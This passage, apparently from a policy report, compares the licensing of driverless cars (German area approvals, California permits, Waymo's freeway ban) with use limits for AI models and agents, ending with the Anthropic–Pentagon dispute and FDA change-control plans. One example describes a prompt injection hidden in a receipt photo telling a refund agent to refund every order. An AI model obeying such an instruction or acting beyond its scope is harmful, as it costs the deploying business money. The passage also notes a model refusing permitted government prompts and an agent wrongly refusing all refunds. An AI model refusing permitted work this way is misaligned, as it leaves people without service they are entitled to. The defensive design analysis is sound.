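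The test should include the fallback, with ordinary users who do not know when the alarm will come. The time allowed should be long enough for slow responders, and the system needs a safe action to take if nobody responds.

After approval, the authority needs records. UN News (2026) reports that new global rules for automated driving require manufacturers to monitor and report performance continuously, and vehicles to store safety-relevant data. A monitor's alarm log omits the errors that the monitor missed, so someone also has to check a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm.

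## Tests and permits for driverless vehicles

Driverless taxis already operate under permits. In California, a state agency decides which roads a car may use without a driver and can change its decision if the car drives badly. Researchers have also asked whether such cars should take a driving test first, as people do.

### A driving test for a machine

American driving tests mostly check eyesight, knowledge of the rules and skill at the wheel. Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, considered how a machine would do on each. They expected its cameras to pass even a strict eyesight test in good weather, although some prototypes had difficulty in rain and Google did not plan to offer its cars where it snows. But no American test checks whether a candidate can recognise a flooded road or a fallen power line, presumably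 because everyone can. Examiners would have to add such questions for a machine.

Traffic laws are easy to program but hard to test a car on. Human drivers often merge onto a highway above the speed limit, so a car that keeps to the limit may be a hazard. One of Google's cars kept circling the first roundabout it met, presumably because of aggressive drivers. Developers had begun programming cars to cut corners and edge into junctions, as people do. Sivak and Schoettle asked whether a car should pass the test by obeying the law or by breaking it, and left the question open.

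Sivak and Schoettle also considered graduated licensing, in which a young driver starts under supervision, then drives alone with restrictions (no night driving, for example), and finally gets a full licence. This works for people because easy driving prepares them for harder driving. The two researchers argued that it does nothing for a machine, which either has the sensors and software for night driving or lacks them. However, they saw a use for a restricted licence. If a manufacturer trusted its car in everything except darkness and snow, the car could be tested in all other conditions and get a provisional licence that excluded those two. After an upgrade, it could take the full test.

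The argument against graduated licensing is only partly right. Developers train driving software on recordings from the road, so a year of daytime driving may well help the next version drive better at night. Driving in easy conditions also gives the licensing authority evidence about the system at low risk, whether or not it improves the system.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that a driving test designed for humans presumes human maturity and judgement, which a machine may lack. A driving test could still be a minimum requirement.

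Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, proposed a basic competency test for driverless cars across the United States in 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that a company confident enough to deploy its cars on a large scale should find such a test "small cake". He accepted that no test could prevent every crash, but argued, in part, that cities would be less resistant to cars that had passed one. An easy test would provide little information about the best systems, but it could keep out a company that was rushing to deploy its cars.

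Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, put more emphasis on public trust. They argue that familiar routines such as driving exams may build it better than technical checklists do. This is plausible because far more people are familiar with driving tests than with safety standards. But a familiar routine could also lead people to trust a system more than they should.

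The Technical University of Munich's *Autonomous Driver Licence* (2025) describes a plan for licensing cars at the 2025 Munich motor show. The inspection company DEKRA would test the cars in the summer, and companies would then receive a "symbolic, PR-accompanied" licence in front of the press. The cars already needed road approval and a safety driver to take part, so the licence gave them no new legal permission, although visitors who saw the handover might easily have thought it did.

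### Germany approves the vehicle and then the area

German law requires a permit for a driverless vehicle and a separate approval for the area where it operates. The rules are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a transport ministry ordinance. The manufacturer first applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) for the vehicle's operating permit. The vehicle's keeper, typically the company that runs it, then draws an operating area on a digital map, describes the purpose and conditions of the service, and asks the authority responsible for those roads to approve the area. One approval can cover several identical vehicles.

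The local authority has to find that:

- the vehicle can handle the driving in that area by itself, according to its KBA permit;
- the roads along the route meet the vehicle's technical requirements;
- the service would not endanger people significantly more than ordinary local traffic does;
- no other public interest, such as limits on noise or pollution, stands in the way.

Under the third condition, the authority compares the vehicle with the traffic already there, so the standard varies a little from place to place. The authority ignores unforeseeable events when it makes these findings.

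Germany's ordinance keeps part of the human licence but moves it from the driver to a "technical supervisor". Each vehicle needs a supervisor who can switch off the automated driving or approve a manoeuvre remotely. Supervisors must have a technical qualification, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence for that class of vehicle, and they fail the reliability check if they have more than three penalty points. Staff who help them must train every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

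An authority can add conditions to an area approval at any time, and can begin with a temporary ban on carrying passengers or goods. If the roads temporarily stop meeting the vehicle's requirements, it can suspend the approval unless the holder shows that the vehicle can still drive safely. But it must revoke the approval if it learns that a vehicle has driven itself outside the approved area. This strict rule gives operators a strong reason to set a boundary that the vehicle cannot miss.

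Test vehicles have a separate permit, normally for up to four years, and someone on site must monitor them throughout. EVMagz describes one such permit, which lets the supplier ZF test on public roads across Germany, except motorways and other roads with limits above 100 kilometres an hour. Few vehicles have moved beyond testing to road approval, but a shuttle from Braunschweig's technical university received it under the ordinance in December 2025. TU Braunschweig's *Level 4 RAION shuttle receives road approval* (2025) describes the institute as the first German research facility to obtain approval for a vehicle that needs no driver within its operating area.

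### A trial inspection in Berlin

In June 2026 the association of the TÜV companies, private firms that inspect vehicles in Germany, organised a rehearsal of the area approval with a real car. Schneider (2026) explains in the association's letter to the transport ministry, *Simulationsprojekt Überprüfung einer Realfahrt im Rahmen der Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung*, that an earlier rehearsal with the KBA and the state of Baden-Württemberg left out the test drive because nobody had a vehicle. This time the Technical University of Munich supplied its research car, EDGAR, and played the part of a keeper applying for approval. Berlin's transport department took part as the authority that would decide on a real application.

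The imaginary operating area ran from the transport ministry to an events venue across the city. The university specified the operational design domain (ODD) itself, and its team set aside a week in April to map the route. Meanwhile, inspectors worked out how to score the driving.

All About Industries (2026) reports that EDGAR drove the route three times while three inspection teams independently scored it on driving tasks from the official guidelines. The association concluded that the method was practical, that the measuring equipment was good enough for ordinary inspections, and that the car had driven safely and reliably. It acknowledged that EDGAR could not get a regular permit because the car had no technical supervision system. The trial used a safety driver instead, so it skipped that part of the approval.

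Three drives provide very little evidence about the car. By the same formula as the rule of three, three clean runs rule out only a failure rate above 63% per run, and the team had mapped the route beforehand. But the trial mainly tested the inspectors. Its most useful result would be how closely the three teams' scores agreed, because whether a company passes should not depend on which team inspects it. The published summary does not include the scores. The association also has a reason to find such inspections practical, because its members would earn money from them.

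The association's president argued that a car needs testing in each area because traffic lights and signals differ between cities. This is a fair point, and it implies that a pass in Berlin would give officials in Hamburg only part of the information they need. The association also wants inspectors to have access to the vehicle's safety data, which would show what three drives cannot, such as how often the car brakes hard.

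### California's three stages

California admits driverless cars in stages. Writing for the World Economic Forum (2018), an engineer of autonomous shuttles had suggested a similar approach, modelled on the phases of drug trials. The state's current rules date from April 2026. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which also licenses human drivers, summarises them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

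| Stage | Who controls the car | Requirement before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Software, with a person ready to take over | 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles |
| Driverless testing | Software, with remote staff available | The same distance again, and a safety case |
| Deployment | Software, in service to the public | None |

The safety case is an assurance case that covers the vehicle's hardware, its software and the company's operations. Under the rules the California DMV adopted, a company may not deploy its vehicles on any public road until the department has approved its application. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers.

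The required distance is short. Even if a car covered 50,000 miles without a crash, the rule of three would rule out only crash rates above one in 17,000 miles, about 30 times the rate Americans report. A company with a few hundred cars could drive that far in a day or two. The requirement ensures that a company has some experience, but most of the argument for safety has to come from the safety case.

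Each permit also limits where and how the cars may drive. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, received California's first driverless testing permit in 2018. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) reports that the permit covered day and night driving in a mapped area, on streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits up to 65 miles an hour. In November 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles extended the permitted area from parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Waymo had not yet said when it would serve the new places, so the permitted area was much larger than the area it served.

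The 2026 rules added ways to restrain a company that already has a permit. Police can send the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation. Emergency officials can close an area electronically, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its cars out. Most importantly for Waymo, the department can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions when public safety requires it.

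### National and international rules

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, national government ministers can authorise a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances intended for it. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and ministers can later vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Taxi-like services need a separate permit, with the consent of the local taxi licensing authority.

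The Act aims for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. It is also harder to measure, because crash statistics do not separate careful drivers from the rest. Britain planned to allow public trials from spring 2026, ahead of the full system. However, a newspaper article on Magzter (2025) noted that the detailed rules were unfinished and that some cars might keep a safety driver for a while.

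The new United Nations rules on automated driving, which require performance monitoring and data storage, mostly cover the vehicle and its manufacturer. A country that adopts them must still decide which roads to open to automated vehicles. Many countries outside North America accept one another's vehicle approvals under a 1958 UN agreement. The United States has not joined it, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

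In the United States, the federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles, and the states have regulated drivers. Software that drives a car falls under both. The federal safety agency can investigate a defect and seek a recall, while a state can decide whether the car may operate on its roads. The Senate held a hearing on self-driving cars in early 2026. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, told senators that letting ordinary people drive two-ton machines had itself been "an enormous social experiment".

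### Waymo on the freeways

On 18 May 2026 Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post by a passenger who wrote that his car had "blasted through cones", swerved round trucks and sped away from the police. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles to change their software. According to KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026), the update improved how the cars recognised construction zones and chose their routes. Freeway rides resumed at the end of July after a two-month pause.

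In the second week of November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Around the same time, another car on Interstate 280 appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department's finding that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people and equipment were working. The department pointed out that the problem had continued despite the restrictions it imposed after May and the corrections Waymo had made.

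On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It did so by changing the company's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The public heard about it six days later. The restriction has no fixed end date and lasts until Waymo shows the department that its corrections are effective.

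Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt near Burlingame and that its cars had hit nothing, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It also stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country while it reviewed their performance. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Testing with trained specialists would continue, according to *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026). The service continued on city streets, with more than half a million rides a week nationwide.

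By 30 November Waymo had issued two safety recalls on a single day, Carscoops reported, and one of them still had no fix.

### The crash record

Waymo's overall safety record is good. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to an analysis reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but the difference is so large that modest errors in the comparison would not reverse it.

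The record and the ban are compatible, because the record is an average over all of Waymo's driving. As an invented example, suppose 2% of the miles were on freeways, human drivers had the same injury rate on freeways as on streets, and Waymo's cars had twice that rate on freeways but an 82% lower rate everywhere else. Their overall rate would be 0.98 × 0.18 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.22 of the human rate, so the overall reduction would still be 78%, compared with 82% off freeways. Waymo's cars may be safer than people on freeways too, but the average doesn't show whether they are.

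Crash counts also leave out near misses. A car that drives through a closure and hits nobody adds nothing to the injury figures, even if a worker had to jump out of its way. Near misses are a useful warning because they happen more often than injuries, and the department could act on them before anyone was hurt.

The three cars near Burlingame ran the same software, so a closure that confused one was likely to confuse the others. Human drivers sometimes follow each other into a closed lane too, but a company that quickly detects the first car's mistake can reroute the rest of its fleet.

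### Narrowing a permit without revoking it

California has also taken away a company's driverless permit. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car pulled over, dragging her 20 feet. According to Bauranov's *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026), Cruise's crash report left out the dragging. Cruise lost its operating permit, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors eventually closed the company.

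A geographical limit would have been a poor remedy in the Cruise case. The software could have made the same mistake on any street, and a smaller fleet would only have made a repeat less likely. More seriously, the state relied on Cruise's reports to know how its cars behaved, and Cruise had concealed the worst part of a crash in one of them. Waymo's fault, by contrast, was specific to one kind of road, which the department could exclude from the area where Waymo was allowed to drive.

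The department's freeway restriction was much broader than the fault. In theory, it could have banned Waymo only from construction zones, but the cars had just failed to keep out of those, so they could not be relied on to comply. A car can use its map to determine whether it is on a freeway, and a police officer can see whether it is on one. A workable restriction needs a boundary that the system can reliably recognise, even if this also excludes a lot of safe driving.

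A freeway ban does not repair the software, and Waymo's cars still encounter cones and road workers on city streets. Mistakes there are less dangerous because speeds are lower, but they can still cause harm. Passengers who would have taken the freeway now make longer trips through junctions and past pedestrians. The department presumably judged the risk on streets to be smaller than the risk on freeways, and Waymo's record on streets makes that judgement reasonable.

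The order also applied only in California, although Waymo used the same software in other states. Arizona, Florida and Texas had no need to act because Waymo voluntarily paused its freeway rides there. A less cautious company might have kept driving into closures in Phoenix while barred from freeways in San Francisco. The system for doctors is better in this respect, because American medical boards learn within a day when another state disciplines one of their licence holders.

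The partial ban also helps the regulator. If it could only have done nothing or ended Waymo's whole service in California, which CBS News reported was already giving more than a million rides a month in 2025, it might well have hesitated to act over an incident without injuries. A small penalty is easier to impose early, but the danger is that it is also easier to lift. For example, over the summer Waymo went back to the freeways after a software update, and its cars were in another closure less than four months later.

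The department has not published a figure that Waymo must reach this time, but it could set one. To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. Twenty cars with safety drivers, each passing five closures a night, would get there in 30 nights. Many of those encounters would be with the same cones on the same stretch of road, so the department would also have to require varied closures, including some that workers had set up badly or moved since the map was last updated.

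## Use limits for general-purpose models and agents

California could bar Waymo's cars from freeways because a car's software can determine from a map whether the car is on one. A chatbot has no equivalent map, because its users can type anything and their messages do not lie along scales like rainfall or speed. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸⁰ possible messages of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. Even messages that differ by one word, such as "I took two of the tablets" and "I took twenty of the tablets", can need very different answers.

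The tasks are also open-ended. A nurse, a novelist and someone at risk of suicide might all ask about the lethal dose of a painkiller in the same words. Developers also sell one model to many businesses, so the same weights may run a bank's help desk, a homework tutor and a clinic's prescription service. The developer cannot test the model in all of these settings and may not know about some of them.

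*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argued that a general model's safety cannot be evaluated while its uses remain undefined, because it has too many possible uses. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against the requirements for that kind of aircraft, and no standard covers vehicles in general. Khlaaf wanted assessors to treat general models the same way and repeat the risk assessment for each intended use.

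An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, so that it can act as well as write. Agents are in one respect easier to limit than chatbots, because the company deploying an agent can list what it can do, even though nobody can list everything a customer might say to it.

### Who sets the limits

Several kinds of rule already restrict what people do with AI systems, and they differ most in how anyone finds out about a breach.

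| Instrument | Who writes it | What it binds | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use (US device law) | The maker, subject to FDA review | The maker's product and claims | Complaints, injury reports, checks on advertising |
| Intended purpose (EU AI Act) | The provider | The provider and the organisations using the system | Incident reports, checks by national authorities |
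| Usage policy | The developer | Customers who accept the terms | The developer's monitoring, if it can see the use |
| Licence clause | Whoever releases the model | Anyone who downloads it | Mostly tips and news reports |
| Technical limit | The company deploying the agent | The software itself | The tool refuses the action and logs the attempt |

Under US medical device law, the FDA infers a device's intended use from how its maker describes, advertises and designs it. The maker's knowledge that doctors use the device in other ways does not by itself change the intended use, and doctors may generally use a device in ways its label doesn't cover. A company that sells a general chatbot without medical claims can therefore argue that it is not selling a medical device, even if many customers ask the chatbot about their symptoms.

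The EU's AI Act makes that argument harder for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must consider both the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" when they assess risks. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents define the intended purpose. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, if a hospital puts a triage tool meant for nurses on a waiting-room screen, patients will probably use it themselves. A business that gives a general model a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, including any conformity assessment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act sorts uses by risk without measuring how reliably a deployed agent works, and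 requires human oversight without defining degrees of autonomy.

Developers describe their models in "system cards", which report test results and known risks. According to Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards*, a company that builds on a model may have to design its product and write its contracts to account for the misuse that the model's card discloses. The article also warns lawyers that the results often come from offline tests of the model alone, so they may not describe the finished product.

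Usage policies go further and forbid particular uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic trains its model Claude to follow certain values, runs safeguards that detect and sometimes stop harmful use as it happens, and has customers agree to a usage policy. In the version for national security agencies, a monitor scores the risk of each prompt, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The policy for military customers is therefore only a contract. Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see how the military uses the model.

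Licence clauses are weaker still, because people can run a downloaded model on their own computers. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) sorts 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types. Almost all the licences prohibited discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and some prohibited military uses. The number of model repositories on the sharing site Hugging Face that used the most common family of these licences grew from 209 in September 2022 to 41,700 by January 2024, or 24% of the repositories that stated a licence. This growth shows that developers wanted to restrict use, but it doesn't measure whether users complied.

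One type of clause forbids an unaccredited system from giving medical advice, unless a medical professional oversees it or the work is internal research under independent oversight. The clause depends on having someone to accredit such systems, which is roughly what the proposals for medical licences would provide.

Technical limits do not depend on anyone's honesty. If an agent has no tool for sending money, no instruction can make it send any. Companies can also restrict which records an agent can read, cap the value and number of its transactions, and stop it after a set number of steps or amount of spending. But these limits can control only what the software can measure. For example, a payment system can block a transfer over £100, but it cannot detect whether a polite letter is part of a fraud.

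### Adapting the operational design domain

Khlaaf proposed adapting the operational design domain (ODD) from driverless cars to AI in general. The security firm Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, although it reached a preprint server only in June 2026. Where engineers describe a car's envelope with weather and roads, Khlaaf used five categories:

- the application, such as health or law;
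- the people involved, including those whose data the system uses and those who are supposed to supervise it;
- the "vector", or part of the system where a problem could arise, such as training data or the user interface;
- protected characteristics, such as race, age or disability;
- assets, such as data, money and equipment.

Assessors combine the categories to look for hazards. In one example, a skin-cancer classifier (health) was trained on too few images of patients with darker skin (training data, race) and may miss their cancers. The assessors then rate the severity and likelihood of each hazard, reduce the worst ones, and repeat the process. Khlaaf also warned developers against treating a system as safe because it does what they intended, since the intended use may harm someone.

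The categories work better as a checklist than as a boundary. They help a team notice who could be hurt, but software can't check "health, end user, race" the way it could check rainfall. Khlaaf also left estimating likelihoods to future research, so an authority can't yet use the method to judge whether a risk is small enough.

Hsu and colleagues set out a more definite scheme for banks and insurers. Hsu used to be the acting head of a US bank regulator, and the paper responds partly to a gap in the rules: in April 2026 the federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on managing model risk. An Agent Reliability Profile is a claim that one deployed agent works reliably within a stated scope:

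S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, from T0 for an agent that can only read and suggest to T4 for one that acts without approval inside limits that software enforces. O is the ODD, which covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions the agent may and may not take, drawn from twelve classes that range from reading data to moving funds to creating other agents. C is the control envelope, the set of safeguards a bank chooses for the agent from a catalogue of 55.

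The paper lists 52 candidate use cases for the ODD, including ten in financial crime and compliance, eight in retail banking and four in payments. Hsu and colleagues expect the list to grow. The profile applies to only one installation, with its specific model version, tools and credentials, because the same product is far riskier with access to live accounts than in a test environment.

An agent's tier depends on logs of its actual use, even when its settings indicate a different tier. Suppose a bank says that a person approves every important step, which would put the agent at T2. If the logs show that staff approve everything by reflex, the agent is at T3, where it does the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. Utah's prescription pilots could use a similar rule for physicians who review renewals.

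An agent must also recognise when a task falls outside its assessed domain and then stop, refuse or pass the case on. For example, a market-research agent should refuse if someone tells it to deal with a margin call (a broker's demand that a client put up more money). Hsu and colleagues distinguish this from obeying a written escalation rule, because the agent has to spot a case that nobody wrote a rule for.

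Monitors did poorly at a similar job with photographs of runways. A language model may do better, since it can read a description of its scope. But the paper is a working draft with no test results, and it sets no minimum score. An examiner would need at least as many test cases as for a monitor, and some of the out-of-scope requests should look almost like ordinary work.

Another difficulty is the number of agents. At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on a shared platform, so nobody could examine each one closely. Hsu and colleagues suggest giving the platform its own profile, which would limit everything built on it. For instance, the platform could deny every agent tools for moving money. This saves a lot of testing, but a flaw in the platform would undermine every agent's profile at once.

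### Certificates of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) had proposed a simpler measure, a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The paper defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At the next three, the user is a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, then an approver who is needed only for obstacles and important actions. At the highest, the user is an observer whose only control is an off-switch.

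To get a certificate, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", similar to an assurance case, in which the developer argues that the agent stays at or below a stated level of autonomy. The outside body would then run its own tests. The certificate would cover particular tools and a particular environment, so adding a database tool could invalidate it.

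Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability, so even a very able agent can be designed to ask permission before every step. An agent that can use only a calculator might run unattended all day without doing much harm, so an autonomy level alone is a poor basis for a licence. An authority also needs to know what the agent can do, and the profiles for finance record both.

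The proposed test also has a flaw. Testers first run the agent without help, then add human involvement until it succeeds often enough, and they set its level by how much help it needed. An incompetent agent that never asks for anything would need a lot of help and so get a low level, even though it acts very autonomously. The level is a reasonable guide to how much freedom an agent should be given, but it doesn't show how independently the agent will act.

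Researchers have not settled how to measure an agent's autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) instead bases an agent's allowed level of autonomy on how much accountability the organisation will accept. It also gives weight to whether an agent's actions can be undone, so an agent that edits code under version control could have more freedom than one that controls a chemical plant.

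### A scope for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop for household goods wants an agent to handle refunds. Its scope could look like this, with amounts chosen for illustration:

| Line of the scope | Can software enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Handles only orders placed in the last 60 days | Yes, the refund tool checks the order date |
| Reads only the logged-in customer's records | Yes, through its access rights |
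| Pays only to the original card, and never more than the price | Yes |
| Pays up to £100 per order and £200 per customer a month; staff approve anything above | Yes, but software can't make staff read the case |
| Pays no more than £5,000 a day in total | Yes |
| Cannot change addresses, issue gift cards or create other agents | Yes, it has no tools for these |
| Refunds only what the returns policy allows | Partly; it can check dates, but not whether a kettle was faulty |
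| Passes any report of injury, fire or fraud to a person | Partly; a filter catches obvious wording |
| Declines questions about anything except refunds | Partly; the model has to recognise them |
| Describes customers' legal rights correctly | No, staff have to check a sample of conversations |

In Hsu and colleagues' terms, this agent is at T3 for small refunds, which it completes alone, and at T2 for large ones. Refunds belong with the riskier actions, even though they may look minor, because the shop may not get the money back.

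The enforceable lines limit the damage when the model fails. A customer might hide an instruction in a photograph of a receipt, telling the agent to refund every order. If the agent obeyed from Friday morning and nobody noticed until Sunday night, the daily cap would limit the loss to £15,000. The shop can check such limits by reading the code and trying a few payments on each side of them. Testing the injury line takes far more work. To show that the agent misses fewer than 1% of injury reports, testers would have to write 300 of them in varied wording, and the agent would have to catch them all.

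Every enforceable line restricts what the agent may do, so none covers its failures to act. An agent that wrongly refused every refund would break none of the spending limits. The shop would have to review refusals as well as payments, and let customers reach a person. The same gap could matter in medicine, where software can do as much harm by refusing a needed prescription as by granting a dangerous one.

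### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The shop writes its own scope and can change it. It is much less clear who should decide when a developer and a powerful customer disagree about limits, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did in 2026.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the California ruling, Anthropic's policy for them allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree.

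Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

The government argues that elected leaders and the military should decide how to fight, within the law. A company that can refuse particular uses has some control over operations without answering to voters. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Commanders also have to know that a tool will work when they need it.

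Anthropic bases its case partly on its knowledge of the product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. A company is normally free to decline a sale, and Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for doing so.

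On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a threat, which the court did not think officials would do with a suspected saboteur. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

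A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation made under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority's reasons were specific to Anthropic. Restrictions that the company builds into Claude had stopped the model from performing government tasks more than once. There was also a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a continuing overseas operation. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

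The two courts described Anthropic's control over the model differently. The California court stressed that the company could not enforce its policy or access the Pentagon's systems. It described one case in which prompts were refused, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. The court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeals court gave more weight to how training had already shaped the model. Both descriptions can be true, because a developer may have no control over a model after delivery and still have shaped what it will refuse.

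At the May hearing, two of the appeals judges had also worried that the model was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a fair concern for a military buyer, but it applies to every supplier's language model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is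 Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably rehear the case.

The two limits that Anthropic kept raise different questions. Whether Claude is reliable enough to select and attack targets is partly a matter of evidence. Testers could define operating conditions and measure Claude's errors under them, and good enough results would weaken Anthropic's objection. A developer is well placed to make claims about reliability, though an independent body should check them. How far a government may watch its own citizens is a question for legislators and courts, since no test can settle it. A developer has no special authority on that question beyond its right to refuse the work.

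Neither court required the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, and the California court said the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. A limit in one company's contract gives the public little protection, because the customer can buy from another company. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, but Congress would have to pass one, and Congress knows less than the developers about how the models fail.

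## Updates, re-testing, suspension and liability

A test result or a use limit applies to one version of a system in one setting. Medical boards can wait a year or two between license renewals because doctors change slowly. A company can replace the model behind a medical service overnight, and the hospital using it may change even if the software does not. Fisher and colleagues noted in 2018 that either kind of change can undermine the assumptions behind a certificate. Someone then has to decide whether to recall and recertify the system or let it keep operating.

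### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new authorisation before making a change that affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for developers who retrain their software every few months. The FDA therefore lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and the tests for them. The agency proposed such plans in 2019, the first had appeared by 2020, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

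The guidance now in force is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In a webinar of the same name on the previous version, Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025), who work at the agency, explained the procedure:

1. The company lists a small number of specific changes. It may plan to improve accuracy by retraining on new data, to accept images from more makes of scanner, or to add a claim about one group within the approved population. Every change has to stay within the intended use.
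2. For each change, the company fixes its method in advance. It states how it will collect data and establish the right answers, how it will retrain the model, what scores the new version must reach, and how it will tell users. The test cases stay separate from the training data.
3. The company assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone, compared with the unmodified device, and then of all the changes together.
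4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If problems with the plan remain, the company can withdraw it and the agency may still authorise the device.
5. When the company later makes a listed change and the new version passes the agreed tests, it can release the update without asking again. It documents the change in its own quality system.

Their example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers and comes with an imaging drug. The plan allowed the company to speed up detection if accuracy stayed at or above a set level. After retraining, the system processed images 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so the company could release it. The company also wanted a version for a different dose of the drug, but this needed a new application because the plan did not mention it.

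The comparison with the original device guards against a gradual loss of accuracy. If each version only had to come within one percentage point of the version before it, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points while passing every test.

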